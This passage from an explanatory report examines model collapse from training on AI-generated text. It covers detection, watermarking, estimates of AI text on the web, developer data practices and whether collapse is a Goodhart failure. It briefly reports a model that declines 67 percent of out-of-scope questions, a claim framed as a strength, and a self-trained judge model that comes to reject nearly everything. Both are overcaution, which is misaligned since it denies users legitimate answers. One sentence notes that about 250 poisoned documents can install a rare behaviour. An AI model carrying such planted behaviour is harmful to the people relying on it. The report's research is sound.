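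Other scores are less impressive. After five synthetic rounds on Wikipedia text, the Llama model averaged 61.1 percent across three benchmarks with the new objective and 59.4 percent with the ordinary one. But the version with the new objective had led by about as much before any synthetic data was used, at 67.8 to 65.9 percent. Both versions lost between six and seven points, so on these benchmarks the new objective raised scores slightly but did not slow the decline.

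### Keeping synthetic text out

Developers can also try to identify synthetic text and discard it or give it less weight. Drayson and colleagues, in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, trained a detector and used its scores to sample likely human text more often for the next training set. This prevented collapse in their experiments and also improved the models when the data included enough human text.

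A detector makes two kinds of mistake. Let e₁ be the share of human text that it discards and e₂ the share of synthetic text that it lets through. Bakshi and Chakraborty give a formula for the human share after filtering, which amounts to multiplying the odds of human to synthetic text by

(1 − e₁)/e₂.

Suppose 10 percent of the text in a batch is human-written, and a detector of synthetic text discards 5 percent of the human text and keeps 20 percent of the synthetic text. The human share rises to about 35 percent, but the batch shrinks to just over a quarter of its original size. If only 1 percent of the batch is human-written, the same detector raises the share to less than 5 percent.

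Better models make detection harder. Bakshi and Chakraborty note that e₁ + e₂ is always at least one minus the total variation distance between human and synthetic text. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources assign to any set of texts, and it is zero if the sources are identical. If the distance is 0.1, a detector that discards 5 percent of human text must let through at least 85 percent of synthetic text, which raises a human share of 10 percent to at most about 11 percent. The distance is usually larger for long passages than for single sentences, so detectors work better on whole documents.

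Pooling many documents should help further. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) scores a whole corpus without deciding which of its documents are synthetic. It measures how varied the vocabulary is, how quickly the frequencies of rarer phrases fall off, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the documents are. The score is the distance between these measurements and those of text written before generative models were common.

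The threshold was difficult to set. A simple cut-off flagged clean corpora four times as often as intended, so a test meant to flag 5 percent of them would flag 20 percent. More careful calibration on separate clean text brought the false-alarm rate close to its target. Myakala and colleagues calibrated by subject, because legal, clinical and computer-code texts are naturally repetitive and can look synthetic.

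It is still unknown whether the test makes models better. In a small fine-tuning experiment, contaminated text did not reduce accuracy, so filtering had no loss to recover. Removing more text than was synthetic also risked harming the model. The synthetic text was either written by hand or came from a single generation of models, so the experiments don't show how the test would perform after many generations.

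Watermarks let a detector identify synthetic text without guessing from its style. Xie and Hu list them among the proposed ways to filter out synthetic data. In one common design, a secret rule marks half of the vocabulary as "green" at each step, and the generator slightly favours green tokens. People write without knowing the rule, so about half of their tokens are green. Suppose that 75 percent of a generator's tokens are green and that a detector flags any 200-token passage with at least 129 green tokens. By a simple calculation, it would flag about three in 100,000 human passages and miss fewer than one in a thousand watermarked ones.

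Such low error rates apply only to text with an intact watermark. Rewriting can remove the watermark, and people who run open-weight models can turn it off. *ForTIFAI* notes that watermarks are not widely adopted. If 10 percent of a dataset were human text and half of the synthetic text were watermarked, using a perfect detector to remove the watermarked text would raise the human share to only 18 percent.

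### What a filter cannot bring back

A filter can remove mistakes, but it can't restore cases that the model no longer produces. In the weather diary, a developer could use a list of real kinds of weather to delete every "snail", but this would not bring back hail if the diary had lost it.

Cases that have become very rare are nearly as hard to recover. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, 32 attempts include a correct solution only about 3 percent of the time, so the filter usually has nothing to keep.

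The coding experiment by Amin and colleagues shows the difference between accuracy and coverage. They trained Gemma 2 for five rounds on 374 programming problems, using the problems' tests as the filter. The table gives the model's success on those same problems.

| Training data | Solved on a single attempt | Solved at least once in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.7% | 69.8% |
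| Its own answers, unfiltered | 22.7% | 39.6% |
| Its own answers, correct ones only | 62.6% | 69.0% |
| Correct answers plus outside answers | 69.0% | 84.0% |

Without a filter, the model did as well as before on a single attempt but could solve far fewer of the problems when given 32 attempts. Filtering prevented that loss and made the model much more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes, but it did not increase the number of problems the model could solve at all. The outside answers did increase that number, although the improvement barely carried over to new problems, where the model solved 32.8 percent with outside answers and 32.0 percent without.

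The outside source in this experiment was the original Gemma 2, which made extra attempts at the problems the trained model had failed. An older model that has not been through the loop may therefore still produce some solutions that its successors have lost, and the tests can then identify those solutions.

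## How far the loop is running outside the laboratory

Whether collapse threatens deployed models depends on how much new text comes from models and how much of that output developers train on. Researchers can estimate the amount of model-generated text by running detectors over web archives, but they mostly have to rely on what developers disclose to learn how much of it is used in training.

### How much of the web models write

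In August 2026 the Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, published *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took 10,000 random English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots of the web between January 2021 and July 2026. The snapshots came from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use to train AI models. A free detector called Open Pangram scored each page from 0 (human) to 1 (AI), and the researchers counted any page that scored at least 0.2 as showing signs of AI writing or editing.

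In the July 2026 snapshot, 10 percent of the pages reached that score. Among pages published after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, 35 percent did. The second figure is based on far fewer pages, because only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a publication date. Pew Research Center warns that dated pages are not a random subset of the web.

The detector flagged about 1 percent of pages from before ChatGPT, and most of these were probably false alarms. Pew doesn't report how much AI text the detector missed. Pew also ran 62,370 pages through a commercial detector from the same company, and the two detectors agreed on 96 percent of them. Two detectors that rarely flag anything will agree on most pages by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement.

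A larger study, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), produced a much higher estimate. It analysed 5.1 million pages in all languages, corrected statistically for false alarms and misses, and estimated that 24 percent of pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited. Among English pages the figure was 33 percent, more than three times Pew's, although both studies used the same archive and the same main detector.

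AI-written text that the detector missed explains only a small part of the gap. In tests, Open Pangram caught about 72 percent of fully AI-written English text. If it did equally well on Pew's pages, the true share behind Pew's 10 percent would be about 13 percent. The choice of pages probably matters more. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, about four in ten, and Pew describes no such filter. If the same proportion of Pew's pages were that short and none of those were AI-written, the 13 percent would rise to about 22 percent among the rest. Visokay and colleagues also seem to have used a lower threshold for flagging a page, which would catch more of the lightly edited text, since their detector flagged 4.5 percent of English-only pages from before 2022.

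The estimate for pages with no English, 17 percent, is less certain. The detector caught only 36 percent of non-English AI text in tests, and more than half of the non-English pages were in languages the tests did not cover.

### Pages, articles and whole sites

Other researchers have counted only new material. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, took the oldest copy of each sampled page in the Internet Archive and tested its longest paragraph for AI-generated text. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing agency Graphite, covers 55,400 dated English articles and averages the results of three commercial detectors. Graphite's figure is the highest.

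*DeGenTWeb* (He, Govindan and colleagues, 2026) classified whole sites by combining detector scores from 15 pages of each. It counts a site as machine-written only if models wrote most of its prose, not if the owner only polished the text with AI. In tests, the method wrongly flagged 0.12 percent of human-written sites and missed about 2 percent of machine-written ones, though it misses more text from the newest models. Only 117,000 of the 1.3 million sites in the sample had enough English prose to classify.

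| Study | What it counts | Date | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Dated English pages published since ChatGPT | July 2026 | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages with enough text, all languages | August 2026 | 24% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly published English pages | Mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles | Early 2026 | 50% |
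| He, Govindan and colleagues | Sites with mostly machine-written prose | January to July 2026 | 21% |

The estimates for new English text, 35 to 50 percent, correspond most closely to the synthetic fraction of a new batch in the earlier calculations. In a growing pool of unlabelled data, old errors fade more slowly than sampling noise once that fraction exceeds one half, and the raw English web is close to that point. But the calculation assumes that models wrote the synthetic examples outright, whereas most of these studies include human text that a model only edited. The studies also count pages or articles, while a developer would want the share of words.

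Graphite found that the share of new articles generated by AI has been level since early 2025. Visokay and colleagues found that the share of all pages with AI text rose by 8.1 percentage points a year over the same period, compared with 4.6 in the two years before. Even if the share of new articles is level, the share of all pages can keep rising as old pages disappear, but this alone would not make it rise faster. AI use may have spread later to other kinds of page, such as shop and company pages, or owners may be using AI to rewrite old pages. Some AI articles may also have become harder to detect. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that three commercial detectors caught nearly all text from simple prompts but missed 10 to 18 percent when models imitated a particular author.

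AI text is also more common on sites with fewer links from well-linked sites. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by the number of such links and found AI text on 12 percent of pages in the top group, which includes WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, and 27 percent in the bottom group, which holds 90 percent of sites. The lower groups include a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and an Elks Lodge in Florida. Much of the web's rare local knowledge is probably on sites like these. If the rabbit breeder uses a chatbot only to write up known facts, those facts survive, as they do in rephrased training text, but a page whose facts come from the chatbot adds nothing new.

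### What developers train on

The largest developers disclose little about their training data. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra, published under the EU's AI Act, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text from public sources, partnerships, human writers and models. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* also lists synthetic data and material from users and human trainers. Anthropic uses data that it generates internally and conversations from users who have agreed to this use. The law firm Goodwin (2026) points out that both companies' California disclosures describe sources only in general categories, without naming specific datasets. Outsiders therefore cannot work out what fraction of the training data is synthetic.

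Smaller developers give more detail. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens to train Arcee's Trinity models. About 6.5 trillion of these were rephrased web pages, chosen for their quality. Another trillion were in languages other than English, and 800 billion were code. Trinity Large trained on 17 trillion tokens, sampled in proportion from a mixture of 20 trillion. If all the synthetic text went into that mixture, it made up about 40 percent of the total, a share the developer chose deliberately.

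The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a corpus of 10.6 trillion tokens that supplements public source code and web pages with synthetic code data. Models wrote tests, code reviews, summaries of programs and translations between programming languages. Most of these tasks start from an existing program, much as rephrasing starts from an existing page.

*It's All Training* (2026) goes furthest, with models trained only on synthetic text built from 50,000 Wikipedia articles. They scored highest for their size on a test of factual accuracy, with 10 to 140 times fewer training tokens than their competitors. When asked about people and things outside those articles, one of the models declined to answer in 67 percent of cases, compared with 7 percent for a similar model trained on web text. The paper presents this as a strength because declining is better than inventing an answer. Frequent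 refusals would also be expected from a model whose training text covers no rare subjects beyond those in the 50,000 articles.

Developers also look for text from before 2022, which was almost certainly written by humans. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that nobody needs to start setting such text aside, because the leading laboratories have already collected it. Printed books are another source. The Chinese technology outlet TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* (roughly, "AI companies snap up used books in bulk") recounts a July 2026 investigation by 404 Media into ISBNdb, a book database company that buys used books for AI developers in orders of 1,000 to a million. ISBNdb advertises that books printed before 2022 are free of AI text. Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars on printed books and scanned them in a programme that began in early 2024. Fear of collapse may not be the motive for these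 purchases, since books are also long and edited, and in the United States purchased copies are legally safer to use than pirated ones.

Not every developer takes precautions. *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) lists data cleaning, watermarks and policies on synthetic data as the usual responses, and adds "in some cases, blissful ignorance".

### How this differs from the laboratory loops

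None of these practices fits the replace regime. Common Crawl still offers its old snapshots, and Visokay and colleagues used 30 of them, from 2019 to 2021, to measure false alarms. Each snapshot in their study has more than a billion pages with enough text to analyse. A developer who worries about recent pages can train on the old snapshots instead, though they contain nothing about later events.

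Developers also control how synthetic text enters the training set. In the *Nature* experiment, each model continued passages and nobody checked the results. By contrast, a rephrasing model rewrites a page that somebody selected, and its output may be filtered further. Some of the reassuring theory is equally far from practice. Bertrand and colleagues' stability result requires each model to start from its predecessor's parameters, and Schaeffer and colleagues know of no frontier model trained this way.

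Ordinary quality filters offer less protection against unplanned synthetic text. Before classifying sites, He, Govindan and colleagues removed pages that failed the quality filter used for Dolma, a public training corpus. This filter discards text with heavy repetition, too few common words or too many incomplete lines, so it is unlikely to reject a chatbot's fluent prose. Of the sites that still had enough pages to classify, 21 percent were mostly machine-written.

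A typical developer therefore keeps old human data and adds some fresh human data, along with synthetic data that is included both deliberately and by accident. This is closest to accumulation with fresh data, for which the theory predicts a bounded average error if the synthetic text does not have the same bias in every round.

### When models learn from one another

AI-generated text on the web comes from many models, so a new model learns from its competitors' output as well as its predecessors'. Dolezal and colleagues consider it an open question whether collapse requires a model to train on its own predecessors' output.

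*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents such a system as a network. An arrow from one model to another means the second trains on the first one's output. Sources of human data and models that never change have no incoming arrows, so both count as stable sources. In every round, each of the other models trains on new batches from all the sources and models that point to it.

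A model is unstable if no chain of arrows leads to it from a stable source. Wu and colleagues proved that a model collapses if it is unstable or if it learns, directly or through other models, from an unstable one. Otherwise its error stays bounded, no matter how many rounds follow. The proof covers linear regression and, for large samples, a broad class of standard statistical models.

A simplified version of one of their examples shows why both parts of the condition matter. In it, four models estimate the mean temperature in a town, and each trains on a new batch of the same size in every round. The table gives each model's expected squared error relative to that of a model trained on one human batch.

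| Model | Trains on | Error after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| A | Its own output | 101 |
| B | Half human data, half output from A | 26 |
| C | Human data | 1 |
| D | Output from C | 2 |

Model D is trained on no human data, but its error stays at 2 because C passes on what it has learned. Model B collapses even though half of its data are human, because A's error grows without limit and B picks up a quarter of it in every round. If half of A's data were also human, the errors of A and B would both settle at 1.33. Collapse therefore depends on both how much human data a developer uses and whether the sources of its synthetic data have a supply of human data too.

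The developers described above all use human text or text rephrased from it, so their models are unlikely to resemble A. One badly trained model that filled the web with its own recycled output could still harm others. The theorem also assumes that all the models are trained to learn the same distribution and that they sample from it faithfully. If they all used a low temperature, for example, they would all pass on the same bias.

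Several models together can also preserve more rare items than one. If each of five models has an independent 37 percent chance of losing a rare word, the chance that all five lose it is under 1 percent. In practice, the losses are unlikely to be independent, because developers scrape many of the same pages. Learning from one another may make the models still more alike. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work by Vu and colleagues, which suggested that regression models that all learn from one another become both more accurate and more similar.

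### What progress rules out

Researchers have demonstrated collapse in loops they built themselves, but good evidence of it in a deployed model is lacking. Language models kept improving through 2026 while the share of AI text on the web rose, which rules out a catastrophic rise in average error so far. Schaeffer and colleagues had forecast no such rise because datasets were growing in both size and quality.

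The improvement from one model to the next does not show that synthetic text on the web did no harm. Each new model also had better training methods, more computing power and often more data, and nobody knows how well it would have performed with the same amount of purely human text. In the regression example with accumulated data, the fourth model's error is 1.42 times the first one's. If the developer also had ten times as much human data to start from, the error would fall to about 14 percent of the first model's, instead of the 10 percent expected without synthetic data, and the developer would see only a large improvement.

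Benchmark averages can also hide the loss of rare knowledge, as perplexity did in the weather diary. Suppose a test has 990 common questions and 10 rare ones. If a new model raises the score on the common questions from 80 to 90 percent but lowers it on the rare ones from 50 to 10 percent, the overall score still rises from 79.7 to 89.2 percent. Because most benchmarks check whether answers are right, they would also miss that a model had stopped using a dialect or style. Schaeffer and colleagues expect such losses to most affect groups that are already poorly represented in the data.

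Researchers could run a fairer test by training two models in the same way, one on text from before 2022 and the other on an equal amount of recent text, and comparing them on rare facts that predate both sets. Recent text may cover old events less well for other reasons, so they would also need a version of the recent set without the AI pages. This test is expensive at the scale of a frontier model.

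### Is writing becoming more uniform?

Dolezal and colleagues looked for signs of narrowing in the text itself. They turned each page into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how similar these lists were, on a scale where identical meanings score 1. The average similarity was 0.070 between two AI pages and 0.053 between two other pages. The AI figure is a third higher, but both are low, so even the AI pages covered a wide range of subjects. In months with more AI text, pages were more alike in meaning overall (a correlation of 0.47) and more positive in tone. AI pages scored about twice as high as other pages for positive sentiment.

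The same study found no significant loss of variety in writing style, although 83 percent of the Americans it surveyed believed that distinct styles were disappearing. It also found no significant rise in factual errors. With only 33 monthly samples, it could easily have missed a small effect.

Pew's word counts show some stylistic habits spreading. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the rate of em dashes roughly doubled between early 2023 and early 2026, the rate of phrases like "it's not just X, it's Y" nearly tripled, and the rate of words that chatbots favour, such as "delve" and "tapestry", more than doubled. Most of that last increase came within 2023, and the early 2023 figure probably rests on few pages, since few in that snapshot could have been published after ChatGPT's release. These counts do not contradict the finding by Dolezal and colleagues, because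 a few habits can spread while styles remain varied in other ways.

Neither study shows that recursion caused the changes. AI pages can be more alike than human ones even if the models that wrote them trained only on human text. The web as a whole then becomes more uniform as the share of AI pages grows, even if the models don't change. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, most of the loss of variety in story wording came before any model had trained on synthetic data.

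Preference training is another possible cause. After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers usually train it further to give answers that people rate highly, which can favour a polite, cheerful and predictable style. The kinds of sites that use AI may also matter. He, Govindan and colleagues found that machine-written sites are more likely than other sites to sell goods and services, and less likely to be personal. Sales pages tend to be cheerful and similar to each other even when people write them.

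People may also pick up phrases from chatbots and use them in their own writing. Pew counted words on all pages, so its figures include both this imitation and text that models wrote. Counting only the pages that a detector classifies as human would not fully separate the two, because the detector relies partly on the same wording and may classify an imitator's writing as AI.

Separating these causes takes experiments that change one thing at a time. Researchers can measure the effect of preference training by comparing one model's output before and after it, with the same prompts and settings. To measure imitation, they can randomly assign people to write with or without AI help and later ask all of them to write alone. To measure recursion, they can change only the training text from round to round, as Guo and colleagues did. Their experiment had no preference training between rounds and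 no human writers who might imitate the models, so neither cause could explain why the sixth model's wording was less varied than the first's.

On the web, the causes can reinforce each other. A chatbot's text already reflects what raters like. When a later model trains on that text and then goes through its own preference training, the same tastes shape its output twice.

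## Whether model collapse is a Goodhart failure

Goodhart's law says that a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what one wants, stops tracking its target when people optimize it hard. Preference training narrows a model's output by favouring what raters like, whereas drift narrows it through random loss, without favouring any particular output. This difference matters for deciding whether model collapse is a Goodhart failure. The answer affects the choice of remedy, because the usual remedies for a Goodhart failure, a better proxy or less optimization, may not help against random loss.

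### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its best-known form, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as one in which optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. It distinguishes four kinds, which Garrabrant first listed in a 2017 blog post. The basketball example below comes from *Embedded Agency* (2019), and the others are based on examples in the 2018 paper.

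| Kind | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a noisy proxy also selects for the noise | A team that drafts basketball players by height alone misses better players who are shorter |
| Extremal | Selection leads to extreme cases in which the old relationship no longer holds | A rule for how wind speed changes with height fails above the lowest layer of the atmosphere |
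| Causal | The decision-maker's own action changes the relationship | A company builds so many windmills on a windy site that they slow the wind |
| Adversarial | Someone with different goals exploits the proxy | A government pays for dead cobras, so people breed cobras |

The simplest model of the regressional kind is M = G + noise, where G is the goal and M is the proxy. If G and the noise are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, an option with a proxy value of 4 has an expected goal value of only 2. The option with the highest proxy value is still the best choice on average. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) calls the law very weak in this case. When the noise follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the paper finds a strong version, in which a higher proxy value goes with a lower goal value among the options with the highest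 proxy values.

No published work appears to place model collapse in this classification, so the arguments for and against doing so must be judged on their merits.

### Fit to the corpus as a proxy

A developer wants a model that matches human language, but can only train it to match the text in a corpus. Training therefore optimizes the match to the corpus as a proxy for the match to human language. This proxy is reliable as long as people wrote the corpus, but once the corpus contains the model's own output, the model can match it well and still match human language poorly.

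In the weather diary, this happens after one round. The second model learned from the second diary, which has no hail, and its average error on that diary is 0.746, compared with 0.757 for the first model. A developer who compared the two models on the second diary would therefore pick the second model, even though its error on human pages is higher, at 0.81 compared with 0.77.

The gap between a model's fit to the latest diary and its fit to human pages is widest at total collapse, when every entry reads "sun". A model that has learned this fits the latest diary almost perfectly. But if it still gives each of the other three words a probability of one in ten thousand, its perplexity on human pages is about 16, compared with 4 for guessing among the four words at random.

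*On Goodhart's law* also indirectly supports this view because it treats overfitting as an instance of the law. Recursive training would then be a form of overfitting in which each model passes its mistakes to the next.

### How well each kind fits

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) applied Manheim and Garrabrant's categories to reward models, networks that score outputs as a stand-in for human judgement. One can also apply the categories to recursive training.

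Regressional Goodhart describes a single round of training well. Suppose a model estimates the mean of a Gaussian with known variance σ² from 100 examples. The sample mean fits those examples slightly better than the true mean, because it also fits their noise. Its average squared error is 0.99σ² on the sample and 1.01σ² on new human data. In a replace loop, the hundredth model still has an error of 0.99σ² on its own training set, but its error on human data has risen to 2σ².

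Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model does not include this growth, because its noise distorts the measurement of the goal without changing the target of later decisions. When models are trained on earlier models' output, the noise that one model learns becomes part of the distribution that the next model is trained to match. Gaussian noise in a single choice produces only the weak version of Goodhart's law, but over repeated rounds of training it makes the average error grow without limit.

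The causal kind of Goodhart failure best fits a web that fills up with model output. Human writing used to determine both what the corpus contained and what language the model should learn. When a developer releases a model, its output becomes another influence on the corpus. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this can happen even if the original relationship was understood correctly.

The causal account of Goodhart's law describes someone who intervenes to raise the proxy, but developers do not release chatbots to make the web easier to predict. Contamination also does no harm by itself. If a model had learned human language perfectly and generated an unlimited corpus by plain sampling, the next model could learn human language from that corpus just as well. The damage comes from sampling noise or bias, which the causal account leaves out.

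The extremal kind fits plain sampling poorly. *Embedded Agency* notes that "typical" outputs avoid the extremal problem, and plain sampling mostly produces typical outputs. A diary with only one word is an extreme case, but in this loop it came from chance rather than selection. The extremal kind fits better when output settings or raters push in the same direction every round.

Manheim and Garrabrant also count some errors from oversimplified models as extremal Goodhart failures. For example, a simple curve may fit the collected data well but fit badly in the range that selection leads to. Fitting a single Gaussian to a distribution with two peaks is a related mistake, but the fit is bad from the start, even without selection.

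Adversarial effects require another party with different goals, such as someone who plants misleading pages for models to train on. Gilestro cites evidence that about 250 poisoned documents are enough to install a rare behaviour in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the larger models train on far more data. But model collapse also happens in laboratory loops with no such opponent, so an adversary cannot be the general explanation.

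### Loss without a favourite

The main argument against counting model collapse as a Goodhart failure is that drift doesn't favour any particular output. Shumailov and colleagues attribute collapse to the "indiscriminate use" of generated content, which at least sounds like the opposite of selection. However, the beam search in their language experiment favoured some outputs over others.

Random loss can happen without a model. Someone could write each new diary by drawing 100 entries at random from the previous one, returning each entry before the next draw. This person has no proxy and optimizes nothing, but the chance of losing hail is the same as in a loop of learners that copy frequencies perfectly. Under Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, a Goodhart effect must be caused by optimization, so the random loss of hail is not one.

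The loss comes from drawing too few entries, so the copyist would lose just as many mentions of hail without calculating a probability. Someone who counts model collapse as a Goodhart failure could reply that counting words is also optimization, because the observed frequencies are the probabilities that make the diary most likely, but matching the sample's frequencies in training doesn't cause the loss.

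The effect of sample size is another argument against counting model collapse as a Goodhart failure. Goodhart failures usually get worse as people optimize harder, whereas drift slows as the samples grow.

This second argument is less decisive than it looks, because larger samples also make a proxy less noisy, which reduces regressional effects. In addition, fitting the same sample more closely increases drift, and drift stops if the developer stops retraining. Suppose each new model moves only a tenth of the way from its predecessor's probabilities towards the frequencies in its training set. The variance of the random change is then a hundredth of what it would be if the model matched those frequencies exactly. With 1,000 examples per round, the chance that two random draws differ takes about 69,000 rounds to halve, rather than 693.

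Taori and Hashimoto's beam-search experiment gives mixed evidence on whether it helps to fit the training data more closely. Overfitting reduced the bias they were tracking but made the model much worse at predicting human text.

For plain sampling, there is therefore a good case that model collapse is not an extremal or adversarial Goodhart failure, but whether it is a regressional one depends on the definition. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that regressional effects don't seem to be what the original law was about, and that any natural definition that includes them is very broad. For example, an opinion poll's result differs from the true figure because of sampling noise, but calling this a Goodhart failure adds nothing if nobody uses the poll to choose or control anything.

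A rival classification does not settle the matter either. In *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, Mateusz sorts the causes of Goodhart problems into structure, function and randomness. The post starts from the standard definition, in which a proxy becomes the target of optimization pressure. Random drift without such pressure would fall outside that definition, even though randomness is one of the listed causes.

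### When something is favoured

The argument from neutrality fails once the loop favours some outputs. Developers often sample at a low temperature because probable text tends to be more coherent, so they are using probability as a proxy for quality. Doing this in every generation removes rare but good outputs, such as the snakes in the earlier example. The table compares this loop with plain sampling and with selection by users.

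| Loop | What it favours | Effect of ten times as many examples | Effect of stronger selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | Nothing | Variety lasts about ten times as long | No selection to strengthen |
| Low temperature | Probable outputs | Little, if sharpening outweighs drift | Faster narrowing |
| Selection by users | Preferred outputs | Little, if preference outweighs drift | Faster narrowing |

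Even here, what the developer wanted matters. "Dog" is the right answer for someone who asks for the most common pet, but it is misleading as training data for a model that should learn how common each pet is. The setting may have served its original purpose well, and the failure began when the developer reused the output as training data.

When users choose which outputs the next model learns from, the outputs become less varied. Whether this is a Goodhart failure again depends on the goal. It is a success if the goal is only to satisfy users' preferences, but the same process can lead to bad results if their choices are a proxy for quality.

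Suppose a short answer and a padded one start out equally common. The short one is better, which gives it a reward advantage of 0.05. But users also slightly prefer longer answers, which gives the padded one an advantage of 0.10 and puts it ahead by 0.05 overall. If each choice is among very many outputs, the padded answer's share rises to about 92 percent after 50 rounds. Without the preference for length, the short answer would have reached 92 percent instead.

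*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses answer length to illustrate causal Goodhart. Informative answers may tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to use length as a sign of quality. Selecting answers by the reward model's scores then produces longer answers that are no better. In a training loop, the next model would learn from those answers, and the process would repeat.

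A network can also favour some outputs without anyone intending it. Gilestro compared trained networks with pure drift. Two text-like sequence generators spread probability onto items they had never seen, so they collapsed more slowly than they would have under drift alone. An image generator concentrated on its most common outputs and collapsed faster. Without fresh human data, its output fell from thirty kinds of image to one within fifteen generations.

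He could reproduce both departures by adding a single adjustable bias to the drift model. Unlike drift, such a bias has a direction, but it need not come from a proxy the developer chose, so it is a weaker example of Goodhart's law than the padded answers. It is more like Manheim and Garrabrant's errors from oversimplified models.

### When a model changes its own data

The theory of performative prediction covers loops with and without selection. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, if a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default, it may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

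Suppose that 10 percent of a group would default if the bank made no predictions, and that each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point of actual risk. The first model, trained on old data, predicts 10 percent. Once the bank uses it, 15 percent default, so the next model predicts 15 percent, and then 17.5 percent default. The predictions approach 20 percent. A model that predicts 20 percent is *performatively stable*, meaning that retraining on the data that results from its use would produce the same model.

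If each predicted point added more than one point of actual risk, the predictions would keep rising until everyone defaulted. Perdomo and colleagues proved a general condition under which retraining instead converges to a single stable model:

ε < γ/β.

Here ε measures how strongly the model influences the data. The Wasserstein distance between the data distributions that two models produce is at most ε times the distance between their parameters. The constant γ is a lower bound on how sharply the loss curves upward around its lowest point, and β is an upper bound on how fast the slope of the loss can change as the data or the parameters change.

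Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For the bank, with squared-error loss, γ equals β and ε is 0.5, so the distance halves every round. Perdomo and colleagues constructed examples with ε at or above γ/β in which retraining never converges.

### A loop with nothing to pull it back

In a purely synthetic loop, the data that a model brings about are its own output. If a model's estimate of a mean temperature rises by one degree, all the data it generates shift by one degree, so ε is 1. With squared error, γ again equals β, so the multiplier is exactly 1 and the loop sits right at the edge of the condition.

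Perdomo and colleagues' Gaussian example can represent this loop. In it, the data follow a Gaussian whose mean and standard deviation are fixed multiples of the model's. When both multiples are 1, the data distribution is the same as the model's.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that a language model that learns next-token probabilities only from its own output reproduces itself, given unlimited samples and perfect training. The model stays as good or as bad as it was, because the data contain no evidence of its errors. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) calls echo chambers an apt metaphor for stable models, which are models that retraining leaves unchanged.

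Finite samples add new errors in every round, and when the multiplier is exactly 1, the old errors do not shrink. Fresh human data lower the multiplier for the estimated mean to α, the synthetic fraction of the data. This is the pull toward the truth described earlier.

Perdomo and colleagues also proved that, with large enough finite samples, retraining reaches a small region around the stable model and stays there with high probability. This theorem requires ε to be below γ/(2β), so it does not cover a purely synthetic loop. For the estimated mean, it applies when α is below one half, but the direct calculation given earlier covers any fixed α below 1.

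Hardt shows that even a fairly weak outside signal can guide retraining. If clicks on a platform depend 90 percent on how the model ranks the items and 10 percent on their quality, repeated retraining eventually ranks the items by quality. If the model's influence is even stronger, a penalty on large predictions can make retraining converge. The predictions may then have the wrong size, but they still rank the items correctly.

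The penalty works because there is some quality signal to recover. Without that signal, and with a multiplier of 1, the penalty would only shrink the predictions further towards zero each round. This is one reason a loop can be stable without being accurate.

Low-temperature sampling is another example of stability without accuracy. If it reduces a Gaussian's spread by the same proportion in every round, the spread approaches zero and retraining settles on a model with no variety.

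Errors can also grow in one direction in a training loop that has no lasting outside signal, which *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) calls an information-closed loop. The paper describes a model that judged outputs without a fixed set of rules and trained repeatedly on its own earlier judgements. It became stricter with each iteration and eventually rejected nearly everything.

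A closed loop could still produce an obvious Goodhart failure if developers judged each model by how well it predicted its own output. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish *learning* (fitting the current data better) from *steering* (changing the data to make them easier to predict). The first diary model has an average error of 0.77 on its own output, but a model that always writes "sun" has an error of zero. Choosing models by this measure would select for total collapse. Ordinary retraining only fits the data it receives, and under plain sampling it reaches total collapse by chance.

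### A fifth kind or a separate category?

Researchers have not applied Manheim and Garrabrant's categories to model collapse, but several have classified it in other ways. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner treat data feedback loops as a special case of performativity and list model collapse, which they call hypothetical, among the worries about such loops. Hardt also describes language-model loops as an instance of performativity. Bertrand and colleagues see a connection between performative prediction and their own stability results but do not treat the two theories as equivalent. Performative prediction focuses on supervised learning, and they say its global convergence results need stronger assumptions than their results for generative models.

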